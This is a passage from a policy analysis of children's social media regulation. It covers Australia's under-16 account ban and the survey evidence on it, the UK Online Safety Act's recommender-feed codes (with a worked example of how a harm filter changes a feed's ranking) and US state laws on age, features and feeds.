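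The evidence is even thinner for teenagers. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review by 14 UK academics, found no experiment that had reduced social media use among healthy adolescents. The UK pilots don't substitute for such an experiment, because they relied on interviews and let some participants switch restrictions. Teenagers who removed the apps altogether reported better concentration but also the greatest loss of contact with friends, who still had the apps. The IRL Trial, a forthcoming experiment in Bradford, should avoid that problem by restricting social media use for whole school classes together, but it won't show how much of any benefit comes from avoiding engagement-driven ranking.

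### The dispute over teenage mental health

Depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in many Western countries in the 2010s. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks the move of teenage social life onto phones was a major cause. Critics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion.

Haidt and Rausch now separate the claim that social media is unsafe for adolescents today from the claim that it drove the historical rise, and they consider the first much easier to establish. Besides the trials, they cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those on social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those on it for under an hour. They also cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the US in which mental health got worse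 after fast internet reached a region.

When Facebook spread from college to college in the US between 2004 and 2006, students' symptoms of mental illness rose soon after it arrived. Engagement ranking can hardly explain that rise, because Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006. Social comparison or less time spent together could explain it.

Odgers replies that young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently, which would produce the same correlations. Haidt and Rausch say the studies she cites don't show this. The journalist Mathew Ingram describes a recent University of Manchester study that supports Odgers, in which time on social media didn't predict later anxiety or depression symptoms in girls or boys. His *Social media and teen mental health* also describes a study in which boys who used no social media were at greater risk than heavy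 users by late adolescence. But boys who abstain while their friends use social media are in the position the trap model predicts is worst, so this result is little evidence about the effects of a ban that covers their friends too.

Expert bodies disagree. The US Surgeon General's office recommended tighter limits on children's access, while the National Academies warned against going beyond the data. These two reports and one from the American Psychological Association shared less than 1% of their sources, according to *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026). The DSIT review probably gives the fairest summary of the research. It found a small but consistent correlation between time on social media and poorer mental health, and some evidence that the social media use comes first. It rated only one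 of seven earlier reviews as high quality, and judged that whether social media use causes poorer mental health across the whole population remains an open question.

Haidt and Rausch argue that to justify a ban, the evidence need only show that harm is more likely than not, because children would lose little by waiting until 16 but could be badly harmed if an unsafe product stayed in place. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but it assumes that children would lose little by waiting. In one US survey they cite, 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it helped them feel accepted or supported. A ban that covered all their friends would take away part of that benefit, but it would also reduce the harm of being left out.

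If the sceptics are right, a ban would do less for average mental health than its supporters expect, and might do some harm. Many critics of bans would rather regulate design. Turner Lee, Stewart and Oxenstierna (2025) argue that bans "target access instead of platform behavior" in *How will bans on social media affect children?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Meta. But someone who finds the evidence on depression and average well-being too weak to support a ban can't use it to support a new ranking objective either.

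They could still point to grooming, sextortion and exposure to self-harm content, which don't depend on the historical argument. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer such direct harms each year, and the DSIT review calls for urgent attention to these harms.

### How much of the case for bans rests on ranking?

If a platform stopped ranking under-16s' feeds by what holds their attention, the case for banning under-16s would be much weaker on self-harm and eating-disorder content, and somewhat weaker on lost sleep. Nearly all of the argument about predators would still apply, and so would most of the argument about bullying. Children would also still feel pressure to join because their peers had.

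Harms from ranking therefore seem to make up a large minority of the case for age limits, though the share depends on which harms one considers worst. Parents who mainly fear sextortion could support a ban without having a view on recommenders. The Molly Rose Foundation, which worries most about what feeds recommend, opposes an Australian-style ban. It wants the UK to prohibit personalised feeds for under-16s unless platforms meet conditions on what those feeds recommend.

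A ban's main advantage over more targeted rules is that it could reduce all four harms at once, whereas feature restrictions would need separate rules for the feed, messages and late-night use. But a ban has that advantage only for children who leave, because a fourteen-year-old who stays on with a false birth date is still exposed to all four harms.

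## What has Australia's under-16 rule changed so far?

Australia was the first country to bar under-16s from the major social media platforms, so its rule has the longest record. The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 took effect on 10 December 2025. Three months later, fewer children had accounts, but most of those with an account beforehand still had one, and very few had stopped using the platforms.

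### What the Act requires

The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, lists ten services covered by the Act: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The Act does not cover messaging apps or online games. eSafety cannot declare that a service is covered, so companies assess their own services and the courts make the final decision.

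A company that breaches the duty can face a court penalty of up to A$49.5 million, about US$35 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The Act doesn't prescribe how to check ages, but eSafety expects platforms to do more than ask for a date of birth. If a platform has reason to doubt an earlier check, for instance because a parent has reported the account, it should ask for stronger proof, such as a bank or ID check.

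The duty concerns a company's systems rather than individual accounts. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* says that to take action, the regulator needs evidence that a platform hasn't put appropriate systems in place, and that finding some children with accounts isn't enough. A platform could therefore comply with the Act and still have some fourteen-year-old users.

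The duty doesn't cover ranking, so a platform can comply without changing how it ranks content for children or anyone else. Since March 2026 the ban has applied only to services with certain design features, such as a personalised recommender, but the Act doesn't regulate those features. The government has left platform design to a separate measure, the Digital Duty of Care. The Act also restricts accounts rather than viewing, so a fourteen-year-old may lawfully watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

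### Accounts and use after three months

Platforms cut off about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, and had blocked over 300,000 more by early March. Fewer children were affected than these figures suggest, because many had several accounts, some accounts were dormant, and a single login can cover several services from one company, including ones the child never opened.

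Surveys are a better guide, and the most detailed is eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026, and reports results for the 803 children who were still under 16. The table shows the main changes.

| Children aged 10–15 | Before | After three months |
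|---|---|---|
| Have an account on one of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used one of the ten in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Use messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Play online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Think most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Think children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Use social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

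The first two rows don't show how many children gained or lost accounts between the surveys. Out of every 100 children, 37 had an account both times and five had one only at the second survey. Thirteen had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Ten of those thirteen still used the platforms without an account, so only about three in 100 went from having an account to not using the platforms at all.

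The results for individual platforms show the same thing.

| Platform | Have an account | Used in the past four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% → 23.3% | 78.0% → 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% → 21.7% | 35.8% → 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% → 23.3% | 31.5% → 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% → 19.3% | 26.4% → 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% → 11.2% | 17.3% → 17.2% |

On TikTok, account ownership fell by 6.5 percentage points, but use fell by only 1.2. Use fell by a statistically significant amount only on Snapchat, perhaps because it centres on messaging and offers little to someone without an account.

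Children also said they used social media about as often as before, with around three in five using it at least daily in both surveys. Only boys reported a drop, and it was small. In the second survey, children who used social media estimated that they spent just over two hours on it on a school day and almost four hours on a weekend day. eSafety hadn't asked about hours before the ban, so these figures show only that use was still heavy.

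Other surveys also found that most children stayed on social media. TechSpot reports a Molly Rose Foundation survey in which 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who'd had accounts before the ban could still get into at least one. Greenhalgh's *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban* reports a poll of 1,500 teenagers aged 13 to 15 for the broadcaster 7NEWS, in which 85% were using social media daily.

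The most favourable figures come from parents. In January and February, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds. The share who said their child had an account had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%, almost twice the drop that children reported in a slightly later survey. The two surveys covered different age ranges, but in the later one, a third of the parents whose children used social media didn't know that they did, so I trust the children's answers more.

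### Did the rule cause the fall?

eSafety had no unrestricted group for comparison, because the rule covered every under-16 in the country at once. It compared the same children before and after, and other things changed over those four months. Some children may have denied having an account because they knew they weren't supposed to, which would exaggerate the fall. On the other hand, children take up social media as they get older, so without the rule ownership would probably have risen slightly, and the true effect could be larger than ten points.

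*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) surveyed 436 adolescents before the rule began and 408 of them again about three months after. At the second survey, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Daily social media use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

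If the 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have followed the older group, the rule cut their daily use by about 18 percentage points, twice what a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Barnes and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it rests on only about 100 older teenagers, whose lives were changing in other ways because 16 is also the age when Australians can get a learner's driving licence and move into senior schooling.

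The study's main test compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday should be the effect of the rule. Barnes and colleagues found a difference of 5 percentage points in daily use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The estimate included only the 87 teenagers closest to the cut-off, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points. Some of those just over 16 had also been under 16 when the rule began and may have lost accounts, which would make any jump harder to detect.

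The headline of the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) fairly describes how many teenagers stayed on social media. But the comparison at age 16 couldn't have ruled out even a very large effect, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the rule did nothing.

### Where children went, and what they now believe

Messaging apps gained the most in Barnes and colleagues' study, where 20–54% of each age group said they had spent more time on messaging since the rule began and 3–13% said they had spent less. For games and for social media outside the ban, about as many reported a decrease as an increase. However, eSafety found growth on two platforms outside its list of ten, with Pinterest rising from 16.6% to 21.8% of children and BeReal from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit and Kick, which the ban covers, also grew.

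The timing of the surveys may explain part of the shift. eSafety ran the first around the end of the school year and the second during term, which it suggests is a reason children reported doing more homework. The timing could also help explain the change in messaging, since classmates have more to arrange during term.

A child who swapped TikTok for a group chat would escape engagement ranking, but classmates could still bully her there. So far, most children don't seem to have made that swap. Girls used messaging apps more often but used social media as often as before, so they apparently added one to the other. In its March update, eSafety also reported no significant migration to services that ignore the rule, and suggested that children's friends weren't on them. Children have little reason to join a new platform without their friends, which is part of the same collective trap that makes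 it hard to leave an old one.

The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use of the ten platforms fell by only about four. The share of parents who agreed that accounts were common in their child's peer group fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. That pressure eased mainly for parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents who had always refused to allow accounts said the law made refusing easier.

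These shifts matter because a ban can end the trap only if children expect their friends to leave too. But 74% still thought most children their age used social media, far from the two-thirds compliance that teenagers in the Australian trap study wanted before complying themselves. eSafety acknowledges that publicity about the ban could also have changed these beliefs without anyone's friends leaving.

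Some children who left social media were worse off for it. One who missed posting on Instagram told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out". A parent described a 14-year-old who came off Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed being disconnected, but went back because some friends were still there. But another teenager reported feeling less left out because more friends had gone.

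Parents' awareness fell most among the youngest children. Among 10- to 12-year-olds who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume the law has worked. The publicity before December may also have made parents unusually attentive at the first survey. Children who hide their use may be slower to ask for help when a stranger threatens them.

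eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress. Before the ban, 43.8% expected it to affect them badly and 19.3% expected it to do them good. Afterwards, 65.4% said it had made no difference, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Complaints to eSafety about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts were also much the same in January and February 2026 as a year earlier.

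We can't learn much from this about whether leaving social media helps. Suppose it improves a child's mood by 0.2 standard deviations, towards the upper end of what the trials with volunteers found. If three children in 100 stop using the platforms, the average for all 100 rises by 0.006 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of 803 children to detect. Even if all thirteen who lost their accounts gained that much, the average would rise by only 0.026. eSafety plans to compare children who still have accounts with those who don't, which should be more informative. However, children who lose their accounts may differ from those who keep them.

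### What feed do these children get?

Under the rule, a child who stays on the platforms sees a different feed depending on how she gets access. Few direct measurements of these feeds exist, so I'm mostly reasoning from how recommenders work.

If no platform has asked a girl under 16 about her age, probably nothing has changed for her. She still has her account and viewing history, and if she gave her real date of birth, she should keep whatever protections the platform offers at that age. One parent told eSafety that their daughter's accounts had stayed active even though she'd signed up with her real birth date.

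A child whose account lists a false age could lose some of those protections. Of the children who still had an account, 37.1% said it listed them as 16 or above. That figure includes both children listed as 16 or 17, who may still get a platform's settings for older teenagers, and those listed as 18 or over, who get the adult version. The biggest loss is probably the settings that stop unknown adults from contacting children, because those depend on the recorded age. The loss in the feed may be smaller, since the TikTok audits gave no clear sign that a younger stated age makes it safer.

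Platforms' attempts to comply sometimes created false ages. At least one platform told users who had listed an age under 16 that they could take an age check if they had entered their age wrongly. eSafety gives the example of Jackie, a 14-year-old who accepts the offer and whose face the software judges to be 16, so the platform replaces a correct age with a wrong one.

In Barnes and colleagues' study, 29% of the 12- and 13-year-olds still on the restricted platforms used someone else's account, compared with 9% of those aged 14 and 15. A girl who uses her mother's account starts with a feed based on her mother's history and age, and her own viewing then influences what both of them see.

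When a child watches without logging in, the recommender has no account history or list of people she follows, though it can still show popular videos and may be able to learn from what the same browser has played. One child told eSafety that they could view only "as a guest, which is limited". Without an account she generally can't receive messages or post, so most contact from strangers and much of the direct bullying should stop. But she also loses any protection that works through a teenager's account, such as parental supervision, and the platform has no stated age to use when filtering what she sees.

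The closest thing to a measurement of logged-out feeds is probably the TikTok audit whose accounts scrolled too fast for the recommender to learn much about them. A logged-out feed could plausibly contain a similar share of harmful videos. But it should be worse at targeting a particular child's vulnerabilities, which the week-long audit suggests requires a history of engagement. For a girl who lingers on diet videos, the main benefit of losing her account may be that the recommender no longer has that history.

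### Why enforcement has been weak

Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said an age check had been mistaken. Each deliberate trick was less common: 12.0% had used something like makeup or another person's ID, 10.9% had a parent's help and 7.4% had used a VPN, which disguises where a user is. Children could give more than one reason.

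eSafety's compliance update describes how little it could take to get through. Some platforms let users repeat an age check ten or more times, when good practice is no more than five. Software that estimates age from a face makes more errors near 16, yet platforms offered it to 14- and 15-year-olds who had already given their real age. Most didn't run an independent check at or soon after sign-up, so a 13-year-old could join by typing in an older birth date. Some platforms made parents who reported their own child's account prove the relationship, for example with a letter from a lawyer.

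By March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by mid-year. In June, the government announced that it was considering a stronger law. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

The High Court also heard two cases against the rule in November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and also argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

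eSafety attributes the weak results to the platforms. It both enforces the rule and evaluates it, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation to a flaw in the policy, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and outside academics reviewed it. On accounts, the evidence mostly supports eSafety. A ban can't remove a child whose age no one checks. Barnes and colleagues also point out that visits to pornography sites in the UK fell by 30–50% after age checks began there, so checks can change behaviour when companies carry them out. VPN subscriptions surged in the UK as well, though, and few Australian children have needed one yet. Stricter checks would probably push more of them to look for a way round.

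### What would full compliance have achieved?

If the platforms had closed every account belonging to a child under 16, the share of children using them would have fallen from 86% to about 74%, assuming all account holders reacted like the children who no longer had an account at three months. Roughly three-quarters of those children still used the platforms. Before the ban, about 52 in every 100 children had an account, so about 12 of the 52 would have stopped.

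That estimate is crude, and I suspect it understates how effective full compliance would be. A child counts as a user after watching one YouTube video in four weeks, so the figure misses any fall in the time children spend on the platforms. The children who lost accounts also had friends who were still posting, which gave them a reason to keep looking. If all their friends had gone too, Instagram would have been much less interesting to look at without an account.

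Full compliance would change a lot, even with three-quarters of children still watching something. The girl would lose the account through which strangers message her and the long personal history that a recommender uses to predict what she can't stop watching. Her friends would lose theirs too, so staying off would no longer leave her out. The Act's supporters can reasonably say that nobody has tested the policy with full compliance.

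Even if the Act were better enforced, logged-out feeds would remain lawful. When the girl turned 16, she could open an account, and the same recommender would start learning from her with the same weights.

The Act's stated purpose is to give children more time to build digital skills and resilience. Barnes and colleagues think it may most help children now under eight, who haven't yet formed a social media habit. eSafety's evaluation won't include these children, because the youngest in its study will be about 12 at the last planned survey in late 2027.

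## Do the UK children's codes change how feeds rank?

The UK started by regulating what services may show to children who already use them, rather than who may have an account, as Australia does. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave services duties towards everyone under 18, and these duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom enforces them and recommends measures for complying, including some for recommender systems. Those measures come closer to regulating ranking than anything in the Australian Act, but they mostly add a filter to a feed that still ranks by engagement.

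### What the Act requires

The Act divides harmful content into tiers. The most serious, "primary priority content", covers pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. "Priority content" includes bullying, abuse, violence and dangerous challenges. The Act uses the term "non-designated content" for other harmful kinds that services may identify in their own risk assessments.

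Under the main duties set out in Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), a service must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the top tier, and to protect children in at-risk age groups from the rest. As in Australia, the duty concerns a company's systems, so one suicide video in a fourteen-year-old's feed doesn't prove a breach. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

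These duties are also limited to content whose risk comes from its nature "rather than the fact of its dissemination". Suppose a girl watches ordinary fitness videos for three hours because the recommender has learned to show her ones she can't stop watching. If no single video is harmful, the harm comes from the quantity and the selection, and on a natural reading these duties don't cover it.

### The recommender measures

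Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* contains three measures on recommender systems. The Act treats a company that follows the code as complying with its duties, but a company can use another method if it keeps a record of how that method meets them.

| What the recommender should do | Which services it applies to |
|---|---|
| Keep posts that may be primary priority content out of children's feeds | Those at medium or high risk of at least one kind of it |
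| Leave out posts that may be priority or non-designated content, or give them low prominence | Those at medium or high risk of at least one kind, not counting bullying |
| Let children mark a post as unwanted, remove it from their feed and show them fewer like it | Those with over 7 million monthly UK users and a medium or high risk of at least two kinds, not counting bullying |

All three apply only to services that children are likely to use and that have a recommender in a part children can access. Under the first two, the recommender should act on a post if the available information suggests it may be harmful, even before a moderator confirms it. The restriction lifts if a moderator clears the post.

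Each company assesses its own risk levels, as Ofcom's *Codes at a glance* (2025) explains, so a company that underrates its risks could avoid a measure. Ofcom collected more than a hundred assessments and found unacceptable faults in many of them. Snap, which owns Snapchat, made significant changes to its risk ratings after Ofcom intervened.

Bullying is the most common harm children report, but it doesn't count towards triggering any of the three measures. A service where bullying was the only serious risk wouldn't have to change its recommender.

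The code handles unknown ages well because its measures protect every UK user except those the service has confirmed as adults through "highly effective" age assurance, such as a facial scan or an ID check. Typing in an older birth date doesn't count. On a platform that follows the code, the filter covers seventeen-year-olds as well as younger children, and a fourteen-year-old who lies about her age should keep it. In Australia, a child who gives a false age can lose her protections.

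Separate measures require a service to check ages for this purpose if it has a recommender and a medium or high risk of at least one kind of harmful content that its own rules allow (again excluding bullying). A platform that bans all such content can avoid these checks, though it may still need them if it can't remove everything it bans. But a platform that checks nobody's age should filter the feed of every UK user, including adults. A company that wants to show adults an unfiltered feed therefore has a reason to check ages.

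### What a filter does to the three posts

In the invented example, the heated argument scored 1.45, the extreme-diet video 1.08 and the friend's photo 0.50. If the platform's software flags the diet video as possible eating-disorder content, the first measure removes it from the girl's feed. The argument still ranks above the photo, and the permitted post with the next-highest expected engagement takes the video's place.

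If the video belonged to the second tier, the platform could demote it instead. Halving its score would give 0.54, which is still higher than the photo's score. Multiplying the original score by 0.4 would give 0.43 and put the video last. The code calls for a low degree of prominence but doesn't prescribe a multiplier, so halving the scores of very engaging posts wouldn't be enough if they stayed near the top.

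There is a good argument that this already changes the objective. Let H be the software's estimate of the probability that a post is harmful, and let the platform rank by

Score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) + 20 × P(reshare) − λH

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. A demotion of this kind is simply another term in the sum. A ban on posts above some value of H is the extreme case, with no penalty below the threshold and an unlimited one above it. More generally, maximising engagement while holding harmful exposure under a cap usually gives the same result as maximising engagement minus a suitably weighted harm term. Someone who counts a new weight as a new objective can hardly deny that this is one too.

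The algebra is right, but the new term lowers the scores only of posts that the software rates as harmful. Say the harm score H is 0.8 for the diet video and zero for the other two posts. With λ = 1, the video falls to 0.28 and comes last. No value of λ can move the argument below the photo, because the penalty subtracts nothing from either. The girl's feed still ranks posts rated harmless for engagement, exactly as before.

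The result changes if H is a graded estimate that covers much more of the feed. Suppose the software gives the argument an H of 0.25 because some of the replies look abusive. With λ = 1 the argument scores 1.20 and still comes first, but with λ = 4 it scores 0.45 and the photo leads. A platform that did this to every post would be trading engagement against hostility throughout the feed, which could fairly be called an objective-level correction. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the argument's score unchanged.

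The difference between a filter and a new objective is one of degree. If the posts that aren't on the law's list keep their order, it is reasonable to conclude that the platform has added a filter. Either design could satisfy the first two measures, but most companies will presumably prefer a threshold because it reduces engagement less.

A filter can still affect later rankings indirectly. A girl who never sees the first diet video can't linger on it, so the recommender gets no signal that such videos hold her attention. In the week-long TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that engaged with mental-health videos got far more of them than accounts that didn't. An early filter might therefore prevent some spirals, including those into borderline posts that the filter would miss. But a recommender that can't show her the worst diet videos will pick the most engaging ones that get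 through, and people who make such videos can learn where the filter's threshold is.

The third measure comes closest to changing the ranking objective, because the recommender has to account for a stated preference. When a child marks a post as unwanted, the platform must remove it and make similar posts less likely to appear. But the code doesn't specify how much weight to give that preference, so a platform could comply with a small penalty that high predicted engagement usually outweighs.

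Children also give this signal much less often than they engage. When Ofcom asked 11- to 17-year-olds how they had reacted to one harmful post, 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past, and 15% said they had used a tool such as a "not interested" button. Scrolling past slowly may even count in the post's favour. A rare signal can still be useful, because a model can learn from a few thousand presses to predict what other children would reject. X's formula already includes a prediction of this kind. Whether such a prediction changes a child's feed depends on how heavily the company weights it.

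### What has happened since July 2025

Ofcom surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and again that November and December. The second survey covered 6,529 children aged 8 to 17, according to the Lisbon Council. The table gives the answers of 11- to 17-year-olds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any listed kind of harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |
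| Saw primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% |
| On one occasion, met harmful content in their feed | 37% | 35% |
| On one occasion, met it in someone's comments | 14% | 21% |

The last two rows cover only children who had seen harmful content. Multiplying the feed row by the first row suggests that about 26 in every 100 children would have named their feed in each survey. If the filters were working well, that number should have fallen.

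The fall from 29% to 24% is the most encouraging result, and Ofcom suggests that it might reflect a reduction in the most extreme material. Our Safer Schools (2026) also reports improvement in some narrower categories, including content encouraging children to take harmful substances and content about harming animals. It reports no improvement for suicide and self-harm content, which the first recommender measure is supposed to keep out of feeds entirely.

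The results also differed by platform. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share who named TikTok as a source rose from 35% to 42%, while the share who named YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook from 30% to 23%. Instagram and Snapchat stayed about the same. Some services may therefore have made progress that doesn't show in the overall average, though the changes could also come from children switching apps.

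These surveys measure exposure fairly roughly. They rely on what children recall about a four-week period, and a child who saw one harmful post counts the same as one who saw fifty, so a platform could have cut the number of such posts substantially without changing the figures much. Publicity about the law may also have made children better at recognising harmful content. There was no comparison group, and four months is a short time for companies to rebuild large systems. The results are good evidence that the codes didn't quickly solve the problem, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

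Outside tests don't settle the matter either. Almost a year after the duties took effect, People vs Big Tech found posts romanticising suicide on UK TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13. The filter therefore lets some of these posts through, but knowing whether fewer get through than before would require results from the same test run before July 2025.

Age checks have changed more than feeds have. Among children with social media profiles, the share who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Among those asked, the share who had encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% to 43%, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). Together, these figures imply that the share of all children with profiles who had encountered a highly effective check rose from about 10% to about 22%. True coverage is higher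 because some services check ages in ways that users can't see, but Ofcom seriously doubts that those checks work.

### What the platforms changed, and what Ofcom did about it

In March 2026 Ofcom (2026) wrote to the services most popular with children and demanded safer feeds, among other things. It credited companies with some earlier changes. YouTube, for example, had banned under-16s from livestreaming and let parents set the time limit for Shorts, its feed of short videos, to zero. A zero limit is a feature restriction, and it doesn't change how Shorts ranks videos for children whose parents don't use it.

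The companies offered little on feeds in their replies. Meta's measures were content filters. It said it would extend to Facebook the content settings for teenagers that it uses on Instagram, which it modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and over. It also described better AI systems for removing harmful posts and keeping them out of recommendations. TikTok and YouTube offered nothing new and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. YouTube did point to existing safeguards that reduce repeated recommendations of some content. Repetition is a harm caused by how content is disseminated, and the Act's main content duties leave out such harms.

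Ofcom (2026) responded that its evidence suggested the TikTok and YouTube feeds were "still not safe enough". It had already used its legal powers to demand details of how Meta, TikTok and YouTube keep harmful content from children, and was considering independent audits and remote inspections of their algorithms. Inspectors could check whether a demotion actually moves posts down the feed, which surveys can't show.

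On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok. It covers age checks as well as harmful content because TikTok relies on age inference, which is software that estimates a user's age from their behaviour. If the software misclassifies a fourteen-year-old as an adult, she may get the adult feed, and the code's precautions for users of unknown age don't protect her. Ofcom suspects that such models miss a significant proportion of children. TikTok told the BBC it was confident it met its obligations, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom launches investigation into TikTok over age inference system*. Ofcom expected the first stage to take at least three months, and the law sets no deadline for a decision.

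By late August, Ofcom had investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers a total of over £6 million, according to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026). Seven providers of adult sites accounted for about £4.4 million of that. Ofcom had deliberately started with the most dangerous services, such as suicide forums and pornography sites without age checks. As a result, all ten of the UK's most popular pornography sites now check ages. Proving that a site has no age check is much easier than proving that a recommender gives too much prominence to posts that may be harmful.

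This also affects the incentive test. A large fine over TikTok's feed would give every platform a reason to build better classifiers and check ages properly, but little reason to stop ranking the remaining posts by engagement, since they can do that and still comply.

### Why ministers wanted more

The government had already decided to go further by the time Ofcom opened the TikTok case. In May 2026 the House of Commons Education Committee called for a statutory ban on social media for children. It also wanted restrictions for under-18s on infinite scrolling, disappearing messages and algorithm-driven content, according to SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026). In June ministers announced an under-16 ban, due in spring 2027, and the technology secretary asked Ofcom's new chair to urgently review the regulator's ability to enforce the existing law.

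The committee and the ministers had partly different complaints. The committee objected to companies designing services to hold children's attention, which the recommender measures hardly address. A platform could follow all three measures and still keep a child scrolling for hours. The review that ministers asked for concerns enforcement, where Ofcom's record can be read more sympathetically. The duties had been in force for less than a year, and no major platform had yet faced a penalty over its feed. Much as with Australia's ban, nobody has seen what the codes would achieve if companies fully complied. Stricter enforcement could remove many more diet videos, but it wouldn't address the committee's complaint.

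Ofcom has proposed further measures, but those it has described so far mostly extend the same approach. In June 2025 it consulted on rules for livestreaming and for technology that detects harmful content automatically. It has since settled on measures for crises, when dangerous content can spread quickly. It expected to decide on most of the others in autumn 2026.

In July 2026 Ofcom published draft rules for eleven of the largest platforms that would let adults filter their own feeds. According to LexBlog, the controls would exclude or blur content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as abuse and hate. The girl's parents could then choose roughly the same filter for their own feeds that she is supposed to have already, and platforms could reuse the software they built for children. This would give some help to the users who remain on the platforms after a ban. But adults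 would have to opt in or keep a default, and their feeds would still rank everything else as before. Ofcom expects to make final decisions on these rules by mid-2027.

The TikTok investigation seems likely to remain relevant after the ban begins, although The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok* suggests that the ban could make much of it moot. The duties protect children up to 18, so they will still cover sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who will keep their accounts, and any younger child who gets past the age check. Ofcom's online safety director reminded companies in a letter that the existing duties still apply in full (Griffiths (2026), *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*). If Australia's first months are any guide, many under-16s may still depend on these protections after the ban begins.

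## What do US state laws regulate: age, features or the feed?

US states have mostly regulated things other than content, such as who may hold an account, how long children may scroll and what data a feed may use. A state that copied the UK's list of harmful content would probably lose in court, because the First Amendment makes judges deeply suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, has challenged most of the laws in the table.

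| Acts on | Law | Main requirement | Key ruling or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14; a parent's consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court allowed enforcement, October 2026 |
| Access | Mississippi HB 1126 | Age checks for everyone; a parent's consent under 18 | Supreme Court declined to block it, August 2025 |
| Access and features | Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act | Age checks; no autoplay or infinite scroll on minors' accounts | Federal judge blocked it, September 2024 |
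| App stores | Texas SB 2420 | Age checks by the store; a parent's consent for minors' downloads | Federal judge blocked it, December 2025 |
| Time | Virginia SB 854 | One hour a day per service for under-16s, unless a parent changes it | Start date of January 2026; NetChoice sued |
| Feed | New York's SAFE for Kids Act | No personalised feed under 18 without a parent's consent | Starts 25 January 2027; NetChoice sued in November 2026 |
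| Feed | California SB 976 | Much the same | Judge refused to block the feed rules, August 2026; appeal pending |
| Disclosure | Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act | Platforms must publish how they rank posts | Took effect July 2025 |

Some of these cases are moving quickly, so the older rulings may not be the last word.

### Laws that leave the ranking alone

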